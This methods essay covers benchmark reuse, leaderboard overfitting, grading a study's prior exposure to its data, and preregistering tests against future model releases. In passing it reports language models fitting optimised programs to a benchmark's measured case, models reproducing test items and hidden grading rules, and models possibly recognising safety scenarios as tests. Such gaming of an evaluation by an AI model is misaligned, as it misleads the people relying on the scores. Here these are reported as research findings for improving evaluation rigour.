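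This makes overfitting an unlikely main cause, but such a large distribution gap could still hide a small amount. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because their public and private test data come from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues studied over a hundred of them in 2019, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public leaderboard scores were also a remarkably good guide to the private ranking, even with thousands of teams competing.

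Blum and Hardt had suggested one reason the damage was so small. Researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Mania and colleagues found another reason when they compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. If the models made their mistakes independently, this would happen 62% of the time on average, but it happened 85% of the time. Similar models get lucky on the same images, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score, just as with overlapping specifications. In their calculation, the usual bound allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, and taking similarity into account raises that number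 about fourfold.

### Tuning on the test set, measured directly

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned hyperparameters on test data, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training a model. Researchers should choose them using separate validation data, but some well-known projects have used the same data on which they report results. Fregonara and colleagues took five image and language benchmarks and eight model designs for each. They ran each design 30 times, with 30 random settings per run, for a total of 36,000 trained models. In each run, they selected the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.

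Picking by test score inflated the results slightly, by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation from run to run. Tuning every design on the test set barely changed the rankings. Two pairs of neighbouring designs swapped places, and each benchmark kept the same winner.

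Comparing the inflation with run-to-run variation understates the problem, because averaging over many runs reduces the variation but not the inflation. It also matters a lot whether researchers tune every method the same way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one design on the test set and left its rivals tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 designs moved up at least one place. Alignment researchers often make this kind of unequal comparison unintentionally. They may adjust a new safety method for weeks while watching the benchmark, then compare it with a baseline they ran once with default settings.

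The experiment also tested a mild form of reuse, picking the best of 30 settings drawn at random. This has a much weaker effect than a long search guided by earlier scores. Even ordinary searches on validation data sometimes overfit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the searches it examined, but did find it in the rest.

### Choosing what to submit

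A leaderboard can also mislead when its test data are always new. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

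To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is unsurprising, since the margins of error were about 20 points each way, but a company that could publish the better rating would have gained four places without improving its model. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points above its true rating. Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have reflected real differences between the models.

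Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. They disclose this in the paper, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Searches run by language models

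Reusing a benchmark has taken less human effort since 2019 because a language model can now propose a change, read the score and try again without a person. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models speed up programs for graphics chips. After each round, the system kept the new program if it beat the old one on the benchmark. Gallego then tested the final programs on a configuration not used in the search. Of the 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the benchmark, 16 did not keep the improvement or gave wrong results.

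Nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran about eight times as fast as the original on the benchmark but 10% slower on the new configuration, because the model had written a fast route for the one case that the benchmark measured. Gallego attributes two of the 16 failures to hardware limits, where no program could have gone faster. The new configurations were also deliberately different from the measured ones, so this was a harder test than fresh questions of the same kind. Still, 30% is much worse than the studies of 2019 would suggest, and in most of the failures the search had fitted the program to details of the benchmark.

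### More than one way to be best

The 2019 studies mostly concerned benchmarks with one main score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks that measure several things and let users weight them as they like. Their findings undermine Blum and Hardt's explanation of why reuse was safe.

When a benchmark gives a single score, models can beat the record by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Suppose a benchmark measures two kinds of error, and three models arrive in turn with error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second model beats the first if both errors count equally, and the third beats both if only the second kind counts. Each model sets a record by some standard, so a leaderboard that covers all these standards has to reveal something about each model. The number of records that models can set in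 this way grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi prove how much test data this requires in the worst case. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow in proportion to log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the test set has to grow in proportion to √*k*, the same rate as without the Ladder. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log *k* by 1.5 but √*k* by ten. Because log *k* grows so slowly, it doesn't take many criteria to reach the √*k* rate, though the theorem doesn't give the constant.

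They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted thousands of "routers", which use a random rule to send each question to one of two language models. He then kept the rules that received favourable feedback and combined them by majority vote, much as in the attack on the 4,000 transcripts. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

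| Feedback to the attacker | Average false-winner rate | Range across the four benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on every criterion, for any router that no earlier submission had beaten across the board | 95% | 88% to 100% |
| One overall score, for new records only | 49% | 1% to 76% |

The 49% rate for the single score is high, partly because the leaderboard in this experiment revealed every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on one benchmark, the rate dropped from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with several criteria.

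This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and the paper does not establish how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. It does show that the good record of single-score leaderboards is weak evidence about benchmarks with many criteria.

### Why safety benchmarks may be the harder case

Safety evaluations usually measure several behaviours at once, as Gringras's did. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other, so a developer whose model refuses too much can emphasise truthfulness, and a researcher can look for the behaviour on which a new method does best. The behaviours also seem fairly distinct, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports weak correlations between benchmarks, so an improvement in one score is often a poor guide to the others. If the scores rose and fell together, the choice of which to emphasise would matter less.

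Safety benchmarks lack some of ImageNet's other advantages. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, while a safety test may have 500 questions, which makes the worst-case error ten times as large for the same number of models. ImageNet also has 1,000 possible labels, while many safety tests have only two, such as safe and unsafe. Theory suggests that having many labels makes a test set harder to overfit, as *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes. Anyone who downloads a public benchmark can also see how a model did on every question, which is much more detailed feedback than Allouah and Duchi gave their attacker.

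But few alignment researchers submit anything like 32,768 models. A fine-tuned model also tends to answer most questions as the original did, and this similarity probably limits the harm from reuse. Safety benchmarks have the features that make reuse dangerous, but these studies don't show that reuse has already corrupted them. I don't expect the rankings of very different models to be badly wrong. I am much more suspicious of small differences between versions of a method that researchers developed on the benchmark.

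### What a stable ranking leaves open

Alignment researchers often want to know how frequently a model deceives its users, or how much a training method reduces that rate, as well as which model is best. Both numbers can change a great deal while the ranking of models stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, the top model scored 98.4% on the old test set and 95.5% on the new one, while an older model, VGG, scored 93.0% and 84.9%. The two models stayed in the same order, but the gap between them grew from 5.4 points to 10.6, and the top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If those errors had been unsafe answers, a developer relying on the old figure would have badly underestimated the risk. Some models with close scores also changed places. On ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, though less than half a point had separated them on the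 old test.

Rankings are even weaker evidence about causes. Suppose a team trains a model to consider its users' long-term interests, finds that it is less sycophantic than its rivals, and sees the lead persist on new questions written in the same way. That would be evidence that the lead wasn't due to a lucky choice of questions. But the lead might also come from better factual knowledge, recognition of the test's style, or a tone that the LLM judge scores highly, and all of these would carry over to the new questions. To support a claim about the training, the team would have to compare models that differ only in that training and separately rule out bias in the judge.

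### Tests that other teams run

Suppose 50 teams each preregister one test of a different hypothesis on the same saved outputs. All 50 hypotheses are false, and no team looks at the data beforehand or changes its plan. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average two or three teams will report a discovery. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 92%. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see two or three well-conducted preregistered studies and none of the null results.

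In *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (2020), Thompson and colleagues showed that, for open data in general, error rates can rise as successive researchers test hypotheses on the same data set. Preregistration limits what each team does, but the error builds up across teams.

Sharing the data can also make a false result look as if others have confirmed it. If the saved outputs happen to make one model look unusually honest, the same accident will favor a related hypothesis that a second team tests on them. Often the second team chose its hypothesis because of the first team's paper, so its plan depends on the data too.

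A team could try to correct for this by using a stricter threshold, such as 0.1% for 50 tests. But it would have to count tests that other teams ran and never published, and the first team would have to guess how many tests will follow. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that even the Ladder needs an amount of test data that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A competition organiser can at least count the accounts, but nobody keeps a list of everyone who has downloaded a public benchmark.

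## Recording what has been seen and grading the risk

Before writing a plan, a research team should list what its members have already seen, because this determines how much the plan can claim. The most detailed system for grading this exposure comes from Peer Community In, an organisation of researchers who review papers independently of journals. Its branch PCI Registered Reports gives each study a level of bias control from 1 to 6, with 6 the safest.

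### The six levels

| Level | What the authors have done | What backs this up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Nothing yet, because the data do not exist | The date of the data |
| 5 | They have not accessed the existing data | Proof |
| 4 | They have not accessed the existing data | Their word |
| 3 | They have the data but have not looked at any part | Their word |
| 2 | They have looked at some of the data, but not all the key variables | Their word |
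| 1 | They have seen the key variables but not run the planned analysis | Their word |

A Level 5 team and a Level 4 team may have behaved identically, differing only in that the Level 5 team can prove it. Level 3 depends on the difference between having a file and reading it. For example, PCI Registered Reports gave Level 3 to a study of brain activity in people with tinnitus. The team already had at least some of the data but certified that it had not observed any of it.

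The platform won't consider a study at Level 0, where the authors already know how the planned analyses come out. It also warns that authors who begin to discover the "likely conclusions" before acceptance risk falling to Level 0. This warning matters a great deal for benchmark research, where people can often guess a result without calculating it.

A study takes the level of its most exposed part. If a team plans to combine new responses from one model (Level 6) with saved responses that it has partly read (Level 2), the whole study is Level 2. Pilot data don't count towards the level if the team reports them separately. For example, a team can try out its LLM judge on 50 transcripts without lowering the study's level, provided it leaves those 50 out of the main analysis.

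At Levels 1 and 2, PCI Registered Reports usually requires extra protection, such as a stricter significance threshold, an analyst who works blind to the answer, or a multiverse analysis, which reports results for all defensible specifications. A study can drop to these levels while under review. Authors who can't postpone data collection may start before acceptance, but a Level 6 study then becomes Level 3 or lower. An alignment team could face this choice if a company is about to retire the model the team wants to test.

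Journals differ in how much exposure they accept. According to PCI Registered Reports' *List of PCI RR-friendly journals*, 35 journals accept the platform's recommended papers without further review, but they set their own minimum levels. *Experimental Psychology* accepts only Level 6, *Advances in Cognitive Psychology* requires Level 5, and *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* accepts Level 1 and above. *Collabra: Psychology* accepts Level 2 and above, but requires at least 90% power for anything below Level 6. A team can't enlarge a data set that already exists, so this rule mainly excludes data sets that are too small for the question. Excluding them is useful because small data sets have more noise for selection to exploit.

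In *New paper*, Lakens (2024) argues that only studies at Levels 5 and 6 can be preregistered, and acknowledges that this departs from the current consensus. He sees preregistration as a way for others to evaluate how severely a study tested its claim. For some kinds of secondary data analysis, he prefers open lab notebooks, robustness checks and independent replication. Baldwin and colleagues are more lenient. They consider the extent to which earlier access invalidates a preregistration debatable, because committing to a plan still discourages p-hacking. They add that it can also make unfounded claims look credible.

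This dispute is partly about the word "preregistered", but the word matters because someone who sees it in an abstract will probably assume that the plan came before the data. PCI Registered Reports prints the level beside the abstract of each finished study, and alignment researchers could easily do the same.

### What each author already knows

A risk level is reliable only if the information used to assign it is. In their template for preregistering the analysis of existing data, van den Akker and colleagues ask each author to state when they got the data and to list the papers, unfinished manuscripts and talks they have based on it, with the relevant variables they analysed. Authors also list relevant work by people they are affiliated with, who may have told them what they learned. In the worked example, a graduate student in one author's lab had used a different wave of the same survey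 to study depression. The student never looked at religiosity or helping behaviour, the subjects of the new study, but the authors mention the work so that readers can judge for themselves.

Each author then describes any knowledge that could affect the analysis, whether from handling the data, reading papers or reading the codebook. In the example, the authors knew from an earlier study that agreeable people in this survey tended to be more helpful. Research on other data had linked agreeableness to religiosity, so they had some basis for guessing that religious people would be more helpful. They disclosed this and added agreeableness as a control variable. Their prior knowledge made the hypothesis slightly less risky, but it also improved the analysis.

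Van den Akker and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect knowledge. An author has direct knowledge if she has learned the association she wants to test, even from a footnote or at a conference. She should then give up the confirmatory test or run it on different data. Indirect knowledge, as in the example, doesn't rule out a confirmatory test, but she has to report it.

The template ends with a statement that the authors have filled it in to the best of their knowledge and that no other preregistration exists for the same hypotheses and data. The second part of the statement guards against the selective use of private plans, which AsPredicted makes possible.

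### What the authors' word is worth

From Level 4 down, the grade depends on self-certification. A signed statement still has some value because it contains a specific claim that an old talk, a saved file or a former colleague could contradict. Van den Akker and colleagues think few researchers would lie in a formal statement when doing so could count as misconduct. Filling in the form also makes honest people check their memories.

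A signed statement of prior exposure can't establish that the authors remembered everything, or that what they forgot had no influence on them. The risk that something was forgotten grows with the number of authors. If each author independently has a 5% chance of having forgotten a relevant exposure, the chance that at least one of ten has forgotten one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Baldwin and colleagues also worry about large teams and authors who have worked on many studies of the same data.

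As an alternative to self-certification, Baldwin and colleagues propose an "electronic checkout" system that records who accessed which data and when. A data guardian, someone who looks after a data set and is independent of the research, would run it, and researchers would link to their own records in the preregistration. Some guardians already set conditions on access. The Twins Early Development Study, for example, requires researchers to preregister before they get its data. But many data sets have no access records, so Baldwin and colleagues accept that self-certification is the most feasible option for now.

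A log can show that a researcher downloaded a file on a certain day, but not whether she read it. It can show that she didn't see the data only if it covers every copy. That is realistic for confidential health records, but not for a public benchmark, which she could have got from a colleague's laptop or read about on social media. Level 5 is therefore unattainable for nearly all public alignment data.

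A company with a large store of unreleased agent transcripts could appoint a guardian from outside the research team, log all access, and hand the transcripts to outside researchers only after they register a plan. Teams working with public data can at least keep the records they produce anyway. Bills for model use show when pilot runs took place, version histories show earlier prompts, and an AI agent's session log shows which files it opened. These records can reveal exposure to the data that people have forgotten, but they can't prove that there was none.

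### An exposure statement for alignment research

An exposure statement for an alignment study should cover at least the following, separately for each author.

| Source of exposure | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Papers and leaderboards | Which ones the author has read, and any scores or rankings she remembers |
| Pilot runs | The models, questions and settings, what came out, and whether the main data will include these runs |
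| Abandoned prompts | The wording, the reason for dropping it, and whether anyone had seen its results by then |
| Skimmed transcripts | Roughly how many, how the reader picked them, and whether she knew which model wrote them |
| Colleagues' results | Anything relevant from meetings, messages or unpublished papers |
| AI assistants | The model and version, when its training data end, whether it could search the web, which files it received and what it suggested |

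Authors should write down what they remember before they look anything up, because reopening a leaderboard to describe their exposure accurately increases that exposure.

Abandoned prompts are probably the easiest item to forget to record, because people don't think of them as results. The reason for dropping a prompt matters more than the number of prompts. A researcher who dropped five wordings because the model's answers didn't follow the required format learned little about her hypothesis, but if she dropped them because the effect disappeared, she has already selected on the outcome.

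The template from 2021 has no question about AI assistants, which are a newer problem. An assistant trained on papers about the benchmark can recommend the judge or subset of questions that gave the clearest result, and nobody on the team will know where the idea came from. The assistant can't have been exposed to the results if they came out after its training data end and it had no access to the web or relevant files. If they came out earlier, the team should assume that it was.

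The team can also open a fresh session and ask the assistant about results on the benchmark. If it recites the leaderboard, it has already been exposed to those results. They may still influence its suggestions even if it doesn't recite them.

Replaying the assistant, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with their agents, won't reveal this kind of exposure either, because every fresh copy has had the same training. If that training included the published results, the assistant may choose the winning analysis whether or not a subsample favours it, in which case the replays will show no selection.

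When grading a study, it is sensible to count the AI assistant's exposure if the assistant suggested or chose anything in the plan, such as the hypothesis, the judge or an exclusion. A team that uses an assistant only to write code for choices it has already made can say so and keep its level. Treating the assistant as an author in every case would be more cautious but too harsh, since it would downgrade most reanalyses of well-known benchmarks for uses as minor as fixing a plotting error.

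### Transcripts that nobody on the team has opened

Suppose a company releases 5,000 transcripts of AI agents doing office work. A team wants to know whether agents that run into an error are more likely to falsely claim that they finished the task. Nobody on the team has downloaded the transcripts or read about this question.

This study is Level 4, not Level 5, because the files are public and the team can't prove that it hasn't accessed them. If one member had downloaded the archive to check its size but hadn't opened it, the study would be Level 3.

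The grade is less certain if the team has read the paper that announced the release. Suppose the paper quotes three transcripts at length. Those transcripts are part of the data, so on a strict reading the study falls to Level 2. That seems harsh for three transcripts out of 5,000, and the team could fairly reclaim the higher level by excluding them. But if the paper also reports that agents often claimed success after an error and seldom did otherwise, the team knows the likely answer, and the study is Level 0 even if the quoted transcripts are excluded.

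Assuming the paper doesn't reveal the answer, this is the strongest of the three designs. The team's plan can't depend much on the results, so the p-value means nearly what it would in a study with new data.

### Two published benchmark scores

A second team wants to test whether models that are more truthful are also less sycophantic. Two leaderboards score the same 20 models, one for truthfulness and one for sycophancy. The team has read both, but nobody has calculated the correlation.

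On paper this is Level 1, because the authors have seen both key variables but haven't run the analysis. If they had read only the truthfulness leaderboard, it would be Level 2. But a correlation across 20 models is easy to estimate by eye. Suppose a researcher remembers only the top five models on each leaderboard, and three models appear in both lists. If the rankings were unrelated, an overlap of three or more would happen about 7% of the time. She has roughly done a significance test in her head, with a result close to the usual 5% threshold.

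She knows the likely conclusion, so the right grade is Level 0. Level 1 is defensible only if the authors read the leaderboards so long ago or so superficially that they can't say which way the correlation goes. To check this, each author can write down a guess and their confidence in it before anyone runs the analysis. If they all confidently give the same sign because of scores they remember, they should report the correlation as exploratory and test it on models that neither leaderboard covers yet.

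Evidence-Based Toxicology, a journal that adapted the PCI levels, has authors declare a level and lets the handling editor decide. It typically places systematic reviews at Level 0 or 1, because their authors know the literature, whereas PCI Registered Reports expects most of them to reach Level 1, 2 or 3, so the same kind of study can receive different grades. Evidence-Based Toxicology's *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions* still allows registered reports from authors who may be able to predict their results, as long as the reports are above Level 0. Most alignment papers appear first as preprints, with no editor to settle the grade, so authors would do well to show their exposure statement to somebody outside the project and let that person choose the level.

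### A new judge for old outputs

A third team has 1,500 saved responses from each of two models. The original judge labelled 12% of the first model's responses deceptive and 18% of the second's. The team knows these figures but thinks the judge was unreliable, so it plans to relabel all the responses with a better judge, which nobody has run yet, and test whether the first model is less deceptive.

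The levels don't fit this case well. PCI Registered Reports generally counts a variable as observed once the authors have seen the raw data used in the analysis. But it makes an exception for a meta-analysis whose authors have seen the published figures and have yet to calculate effect sizes from them. By analogy, the new labels are unobserved until the judge runs, so the study is Level 2.

How much this protects the test depends on how closely the two judges agree. Suppose the new judge reverses 10% of the old labels at random. The expected deception rates would then be about 19.6% and 24.4%, a gap of 4.8 points. The team already knows the old labels, so its uncertainty about the gap comes only from the reversals, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The gap must be at least about 3 points to be significant at the 5% level. So before running the new judge, the team can be about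 95% sure of a significant result in the direction it predicted. If the new judge reverses 30% of the labels, this probability falls to about 27%, still far above the 2.5% it would be if the models didn't differ and the team didn't know the old labels.

With 10% reversals, the study should be graded Level 0, regardless of the formal rule about uncalculated variables. With 30%, the team could argue for Level 2 but would need the extra protection that level requires. The team can estimate the reversal rate before registering by running both judges on another model's responses. It should also say whether anyone has read the saved responses, since someone who has read a blatant lie can guess how any competent judge will label it.

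A different question about the same outputs could get a better grade. If the team asked whether the two judges disagree more often about long responses, it could predict very little from the old scores alone, and Level 2 would be fair. Knowing the old labels also doesn't help a team predict the result when the labels are all the same, as with the passing attempts in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*.

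### Where the levels mislead

Stating that an analysis has not been run gives less assurance in alignment research than in most of the fields the platform wrote its rules for. Working out effect sizes for a meta-analysis can take weeks, while running a judge over saved responses may take an afternoon and a few dollars. A researcher who does this privately leaves no public trace. A claim that nobody has computed the labels yet can therefore easily become false, and it is hard to check.

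Level 6 can be misleading too. Suppose a team has seen a model answer 500 questions and, after registering, asks the same model those questions again. The earlier run counts as a pilot, so the study formally qualifies for the highest level, even though the new answers will be much like the old ones. For model outputs, the grade should depend on whether the team has already seen this model, or a closely related one, answer these questions, rather than on the date of the output file.

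A single grade for a whole article also poorly suits papers that test a dozen hypotheses on several benchmarks. Such a paper might contain one test on unread transcripts and eleven comparisons of well-known scores. Under the platform's rule, the test on unread transcripts would receive the grade of the most exposed comparison. Authors could keep the overall grade as a warning and print a separate level next to each hypothesis, so that readers can find the one result whose p-value they can accept as reported.

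## Finding evidence that nobody has seen

A team that already knows the results from its data can still run a confirmatory test on evidence it hasn't seen. It can wait for a company to release a new model, set aside some test items before looking at them, or write new items. These options differ in which part of the study the team hasn't seen.

| Source of evidence | What is new | What stays the same |
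| --- | --- | --- |
| A model not yet released | The model and its answers | The test items and the judge |
| Held-out items | The items and the answers to them | The model, the judge and the way people wrote the items |
| Newly written items | The items, the answers and often the difficulty | The model and the judge |

Anything reused from an earlier study can carry its errors into the new test. For example, a judge that wrongly rates responses as safe because they contain warnings will make the same mistake there too.

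### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol for researchers who use language models to classify texts. It has four steps:

1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the finished procedure, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
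4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule needs the most care, because a vague one would let a researcher skip a model whose results she disliked. An outsider should be able to tell from the registration whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or a model gives too many unusable answers. Their own rule covered general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and special-purpose versions. They would drop any model if more than half of its answers were unusable.

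On AsPredicted's form, researchers state whether any data have been collected. A researcher who follows this protocol can truthfully answer no, even if she has spent months studying older models on the same questions. But a researcher at an AI company may get access to a model long before its release, so she should register her plan before she gets access.

The wait for a new model is usually short. Thomas and colleagues looked at 20 models that the four companies released between August 2025 and May 2026. Someone who registered on a random day in that period would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next one. Going by the release dates in the paper, a researcher who would accept only Anthropic's models would have waited longer, about four weeks on average.

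### How the protocol did in its own test

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the effect did not exist. In the first, a model read 100 peer reviews from 2020 and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. A dishonest researcher might want to show that AI-written reviews are common, but these reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share is presumably zero. In the second, the model compared 100 pairs of food logs, each pair from one person on two consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. Here a dishonest researcher might want to show that a diet programme between the two days had worked, but nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should be lower about half the time.

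They ran 11 configurations of each task on the 20 models. Some configurations nudged the model towards the desired answer, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up, when people might choose healthier food. Others only changed how random the output was, or put ten items in a single prompt. A configuration counted as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the food logs. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also counted as a hack on the next model released.

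| Test | Hacks | Failed to carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food logs | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The last row is part of the totals above it. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026, after studying the models already available, and xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later. Only one of the seven configurations that had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, also hacked Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 had come out just before the registration and wasn't among the pilot models listed in the plan. Using its predecessor, GPT 5.3, would not have weakened the result, since none of the five configurations that hacked GPT 5.3 worked on Grok 4.20.

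Someone determined to cheat could try to pick a configuration whose hack was likely to carry over. Thomas and colleagues tried choosing the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, and the one that had hacked the most models so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed to carry over. Within individual companies' models, at least 50% failed, but some companies had very few hacks to count.

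### How much of the protection is chance

Thomas and colleagues attribute these results to differences between models, since a prompt that pushes one model towards an answer often fails to push another. For the food logs, chance explains the figures about as well.

The 53% threshold is very close to the true value of 50%. If a model's answers were 100 fair coin flips, it would pick the second day at least 53 times with a probability of about 31%, so the threshold amounts to a significance test at the 31% level. A configuration that reached the threshold by luck would have a 69% chance of falling below it on a new, independent draw. Thomas and colleagues found that 72.7% of the food-log hacks failed to carry over. In the registered run, five of the six food-log hacks failed. If all six had reached the threshold by luck, at least five would fail about 40% of the time.

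The coin-flip comparison isn't exact, because every model was given the same 100 pairs of logs. The second day was lower in 49 of them, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score 49% each time and never produce a hack. The scores vary because the models make mistakes. If a model judged 80% of the pairs correctly and made its mistakes independently, it would reach 53% about 22% of the time.

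The published results allow a comparison without these assumptions. Of the 184 usable food-log results, 44 (24%) were hacks. If a hack on one model had no bearing on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, slightly more than did. Knowing that a configuration had hacked one model therefore barely helped predict whether it would hack another. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the conventional 5% level would need a score of 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached, so there was very little hacking to prevent at that level. They chose the lower threshold so that they could detect shifts of about three points with 100 items.

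The peer reviews are better evidence for their explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at a time, it labelled between 11% and 13% of them as AI-written, and the next models with usable answers labelled none. That change is too large to be luck. Some errors did persist across models, with 26% of the review hacks carrying over, while only 12% of all review results were hacks. The protocol blocked most of the hacks on this task because the models made different mistakes.

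Thomas and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by rerunning each hack on the same model with new items and counting how often it failed. If about 70% had failed there too, the new model would have added little beyond a fresh draw of items. They made this kind of comparison for real effects, but not for hacks.

The protocol is still useful, mainly because the researcher commits to one configuration before she can see its result. This protects against luck, among other things. Waiting for a new model without committing would achieve little. Of the 18 models with usable food-log results, 15 had at least one configuration that crossed the line, so a researcher who was free to search would usually have found one. So would someone who privately registered all 11 configurations and showed only the best one. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly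 identical submissions, which makes this harder.

The commitment also doesn't make a loose threshold stricter. A researcher who registered one configuration and the 53% threshold would still have had roughly a one in four chance of a false positive.

### Whether real effects survive the wait

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the protocol accepts real effects, since one that rejected every finding would block all p-hacking too. They resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower in 55% of the pairs, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. They drew 500 samples at each level and counted how often an effect detected on one model was detected again on the next. For comparison, they measured the same model again on newly resampled items. The two detection rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every level.

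This is encouraging, but it was an easy test. The effect was in the food logs and the model was only used to measure it, so any model that can estimate calories should find it. Alignment researchers often study the model itself, and its successor may behave differently.

Suppose a researcher finds that GPT 5.4 becomes more sycophantic in long conversations, registers this claim, tests it on Grok 4.20, and finds no effect. The researcher can't tell from this test whether the original finding was luck or is true of GPT 5.4 but not of Grok 4.20. Testing on a new model suits broader claims, such as the claim that a safety reminder reduces unsafe answers in leading chat models generally. Even then, one new model is only a sample of one, so the plan should name further models to test, as Thomas and colleagues' plan did.

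A researcher testing a claim about one particular model can still use the protocol if the judge can be changed. She can keep the model's saved answers and register that the next eligible model will score them. But if the new judge is likely to agree with the old one, she already knows roughly what the scores will be.

### What a new model brings with it

Testing a new model doesn't correct for chance differences between the test items. If the half of the 800 requests that got the safety reminder happened to be easier to refuse, those requests would probably be easier for the next model to refuse too, and the reminder would seem to work again. The researcher's plan should therefore say that she will reassign the reminder at random for the new model, or send every request both with and without the reminder.

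The new model may also have trained on the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers gave no credit for the reproduced items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

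A model can contain much more information about a test than its predecessor. The same researchers checked whether Moonshot's models mentioned grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. Kimi K3 mentioned such rules while working on 1 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate. If a registered result changes between two such models, their different exposure to the benchmark is one possible reason.

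*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition. But developers take contamination seriously. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the models it tested had been trained on some of that programming benchmark's problems and solutions, and that models did better on the problems they had been trained on.

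In safety studies, the new model may also hardly ever misbehave on the test. In a study of nine behavioural evaluations, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not take the harmful action in any of 24 scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, so a reminder could not have lowered the rate further. The models may be safer, or they may have recognised the scenarios as tests, and the results don't show which. A researcher can guard against wasting her registered test by making a model eligible only if it gives unsafe answers at some minimum rate on separate requests without the reminder.

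### Predicting many later models at once

Some claims are about how scores relate across models, so they need many new models. An early example is the work of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks and reduced them to three underlying measures of ability. They then fitted formulas that predict a model's success on harder tasks from those measures. The formula for unscrambling words, for example, can be written as

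log(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = 2.00 log₁₀(*C*) − 6.11.

Here *Y* is the model's accuracy, and *C* measures its ability by the training compute, in units of 10²¹ operations, that one of Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match it. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 44% at *C* = 840, the training compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

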